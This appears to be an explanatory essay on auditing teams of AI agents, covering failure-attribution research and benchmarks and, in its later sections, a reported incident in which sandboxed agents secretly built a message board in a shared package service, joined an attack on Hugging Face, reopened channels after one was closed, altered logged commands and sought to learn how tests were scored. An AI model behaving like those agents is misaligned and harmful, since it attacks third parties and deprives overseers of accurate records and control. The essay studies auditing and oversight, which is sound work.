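In a team of AI agents, each module is a whole language model with its own instructions and tools. The modules cooperate by exchanging messages, mostly in ordinary language, which an auditor can read without decoding activations. If unreadable interfaces were the main obstacle to auditing modular AI, these teams should be easy to audit.

### A planner, a coder and a checker

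Suppose a shop asks a team of three agents what share of last year's customers came back for a second order. The planner writes, "Count the customers with at least two orders and divide by the number of customers." The coder writes a program that groups orders by customer number and skips any order without one, a common way to handle incomplete data. The checker runs the program on a small test file, works out the answer separately and confirms that the two results match.

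The shop had 1,000 customers. Of these, 600 had accounts, and 300 of the account holders ordered again. The other 400 bought once as guests, so they have no customer number. The correct answer is 300/1,000, or 30%, but the program reports 300/600, or 50%.

Every message is readable, and each step looks reasonable by itself. The plan defines the figure correctly, the program follows the plan for every row it can group, and the test passes because the test file contains no guests. The planner and the coder use "customers" in different senses. A checkpoint like the one Schuler and colleagues propose would let all three messages through if its rules covered only the messages' form.

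*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case in which a chain of agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

### Naming the agent and the step

It is hard to say which agent caused the shop's wrong figure, because a change by any one of the three would have led to the right answer. The planner could have mentioned guests, the coder could have counted them, or the checker could have included some in the test file and sent the program back.

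Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a rule for such cases. Let $\tau$ be a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one and let the later steps adjust. This gives a new run, $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake was a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z\big(\tau^{(i,t)}\big) = 0.$$

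If a run has several decisive errors, the agent that made the earliest one is responsible. In the shop example, that is the planner if leaving out guests was a mistake, and the coder otherwise. People still have to decide what counts as a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to 184 failed runs and named the dataset Who&When. Of these runs, 126 came from teams that an algorithm had assembled for individual questions, and have logs of at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels at first, and they discussed these until they agreed.

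The researchers then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the errors. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most accurately, at 53.5%. Going step by step identified the exact step most accurately, but at only 14.2%. On the longest logs, all three methods almost always picked the wrong step.

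### Better results in 2026

Researchers have since improved on these scores, largely by organising the log before using a model to find the cause of a failure. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) used one model to turn the log into a graph showing what each segment of work received, produced and passed on. Another model followed the links backwards from a suspected error and checked them against the original log.

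In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) focused on hand-offs, the points where one step uses information from another. Their method checks whether the receiving agent misread the information, passed on an existing error or corrected one. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) traced how errors spread and looked for loops in which agents kept trying without making progress. They then used a model to judge which of up to four suspect steps would have made the run succeed if corrected.

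The table compares how these methods performed on Who&When without the correct answer to the team's task. The short logs come from the 126 generated teams and the long ones from Magentic-One.

| Method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best of the three 2025 methods | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
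| Influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Hand-off audits | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Error-propagation model | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

On the long logs, the three newer methods found the right step in 17, 18 and 19 of 58 cases, which is too close to rank them reliably. On all 184 failures, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did best. It identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 97 cases (52.7%), compared with 82 to 86 cases for the other three methods. An auditor using it would still start at the wrong step almost half the time.

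A guess that lands close to the error can still be useful, because the auditor can read the neighbouring steps. Bakish and colleagues located the error to within three steps in 84% of the short logs. But these logs have at most ten steps, so three steps on either side can cover most of the log.

One of Deng and colleagues' examples shows how an error passes through readable messages. An agent retrieved a correct table of successful films, and a second agent used it to compare two top-ten lists. The lists had six films in common, but the team reported five because the second agent had overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in tenth place. The method traced the wrong count to that comparison, as the human experts had.

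The layout of a log can matter as much as its contents. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing any step's text, an older model, Sonnet 4, improved from 20.6% to 48.4% accuracy on the short logs. A newer model, Opus 5, gained only 2.4 percentage points, probably because it could already infer this grouping from the raw log. Liao and colleagues reached 50% with GPT-4o, the main model in the 2025 study. The early scores were therefore partly due to poor ways of reading the logs, and a team's messages may contain more usable evidence than is apparent from a plain transcript.

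Knowing where information came from is less useful than knowing how an agent used it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a map of which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but adding the findings about hand-offs raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. On three of the sets of failures, the method matched or beat an exhaustive check of every pair of steps while examining only 13–23% as many hand-offs.

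### Planted errors and natural failures

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose developers created failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, producing 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Deng and colleagues' method found the step with the inserted error in 80.3% of the 300 text runs they tested. When asked to read the whole log, the same model found the faulty step in 69.7% of these runs, but in only 17.9% of the natural failures in Who&When.

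A planted error stands out because the rest of the run had been good enough to succeed. A natural failure may contain several mistakes, including some that did no harm or that another agent later corrected. When Guo and colleagues' audit flagged a decision as introducing an error, that decision was the decisive one 59.5% of the time in the planted Magentic-One failures and 11.9% of the time in the natural ones. The other flagged decisions may have been real mistakes, but correcting them would not necessarily have saved the run.

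Planted failures can also contain accidental clues. Magentic-One keeps a record of the instructions its lead agent sends. In 636 of 811 planted failures, the message the benchmark's developers had altered was the only one that differed from this record. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing their method, but a method with access to it could score well by comparing messages with the record, without analysing what went wrong.

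The labels for natural failures are uncertain in a different way. The experts judged what a correction would have changed without rerunning the team, as does the model that makes the final choice in Liao and colleagues' method. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that AI judges given identical inputs can disagree about the cause. When a method's result differs from an expert's label, the label may be wrong.

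### Kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 types of failure in 150 records of agent teams at work. The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The researchers then applied these types to a larger set of 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks, where misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of the failures. In one case of inadequate checking, a team produced a chess program that passed the team's own review but did not work properly.

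Human annotators agreed well on these types, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by luck, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agree in 94% of cases. Compared with the experts' doubts in Who&When, this suggests that people find it easier to agree on what kind of failure occurred than on where it began. A language model labelled the full set of records, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), so the 32.3% figure also depends on how well that model applied the types.

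Cemri and colleagues also improved results by redesigning the teams of agents while keeping the same underlying model. An auditor who examined only the model would therefore miss part of what caused the results.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types within broader categories. A sample of 50 runs contained all the broad categories and about 81% of the specific types, but samples of 500 still missed about 5% of the types. An auditor could therefore learn the common failures from a few dozen logs, but could not rule out a rare one that way.

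Some teams include agents that belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures that arise only when agents answer to different people, keep private information or work in separate environments. An auditor who works for one owner might read every message and still not know the private information that explains a reply from another owner's agent.

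### A message board outside the design

All this research assumes that the log covers the channels agents use. That assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The agents were meant to work separately, and the design included no way for them to exchange messages.

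METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway. Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents all used the same internal service to install software packages, and some noticed that they could see traces of one another's activity there. They turned part of the service into a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

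The agents were not supposed to exchange anything, so a log of the designed interface would have been empty. An auditor who relied on the design would have made the same mistake as someone who predicted what the worm's neuron RID does from its wiring alone. All 1,200 agents could write to and read from a single service, which was enough to connect all 719,400 pairs of agents.

Closing one channel did not stop agents from communicating. OpenAI told the investigators that it had switched to a fresh copy of the service on July 6, which erased an earlier board. By July 8, agents in new tests were communicating again, at first through a different part of the service. Some also exchanged files through outside websites. An auditor therefore needs to look for anything two agents can both reach, including caches, shared files and web pages, and test whether one agent can leave information there for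 another.

### What the records showed

The investigators' two main records were a copy of the message board, from which they recovered about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could establish who started the board, who gave out work and when agents joined the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from a single coordinator. The agents' written reasoning indicated that their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

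The investigators estimated how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Environment resets had removed some of the rest. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. They could not find out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12.

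The agents had also altered some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one recorded command differed from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A log is more dependable if the system under audit cannot write to it or change the component that produces it.

Some readable messages were still hard to understand. Agents often seemed to grasp notes that contained too little context for an outsider, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. There was also far more text than three people could read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 of computing credits over six days. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some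 time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR judges that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the analysis agents.

The findings also depended on which records OpenAI provided. During their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI provided transcripts from a broader set of agents that had used the board, and the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

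Records of what the agents did cannot show how training led them to do it. The Decoder reported that METR has proposed broader investigations to try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs. METR acknowledges that the investigations could take weeks or months.

### Logs, permissions and replaceable parts

The investigators still depended on evidence that a single network would not have provided. The message board gave them text with named authors and often named recipients, which they could compare with each agent's own record. If parts of one model had coordinated in the same way, they would have left only activations, which researchers can translate into words, but not yet reliably.

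The three 2025 methods were often wrong about single failures, but across many failures all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible in Magentic-One. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve first. Guo and colleagues estimate that their automated method cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 failed runs they examined, so a company could afford to screen every failure and have people read the most serious ones.

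Separate permissions give an auditor a different kind of evidence because ordinary software enforces them, so the auditor can test them without understanding the model. If the checker in the shop's team has read-only access to the program, it cannot change the program, whatever its model computes, much as a zero weight rules out a connection on every input. But the guarantee covers only the access that somebody has tested. In the OpenAI incident, the basic permissions for installing packages were enough to post messages.

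An auditor can also replace one agent and keep the others. In the shop example, a new checker whose test file included guests would expose the error, but another copy of the old checker with the same file would not. This is a form of ablation, with the advantage that a person can choose a replacement whose job is clear. The auditor must then test the whole team again, because the others may handle the new agent's messages badly. Dragon Hatchling's two translators, for example, worked separately but mixed their languages when joined.

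Such experiments need a team that the auditor can run again. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides 220 failed runs with complete records and working copies of the systems that produced them, so researchers can correct a step and see what happens. To repeat a run closely, an auditor needs the same model versions, instructions and tool results, including copies of any web pages the agents read, because the live pages may have changed. The investigators at OpenAI could not repeat the behaviour of the main model in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, so they had to work from the records alone.
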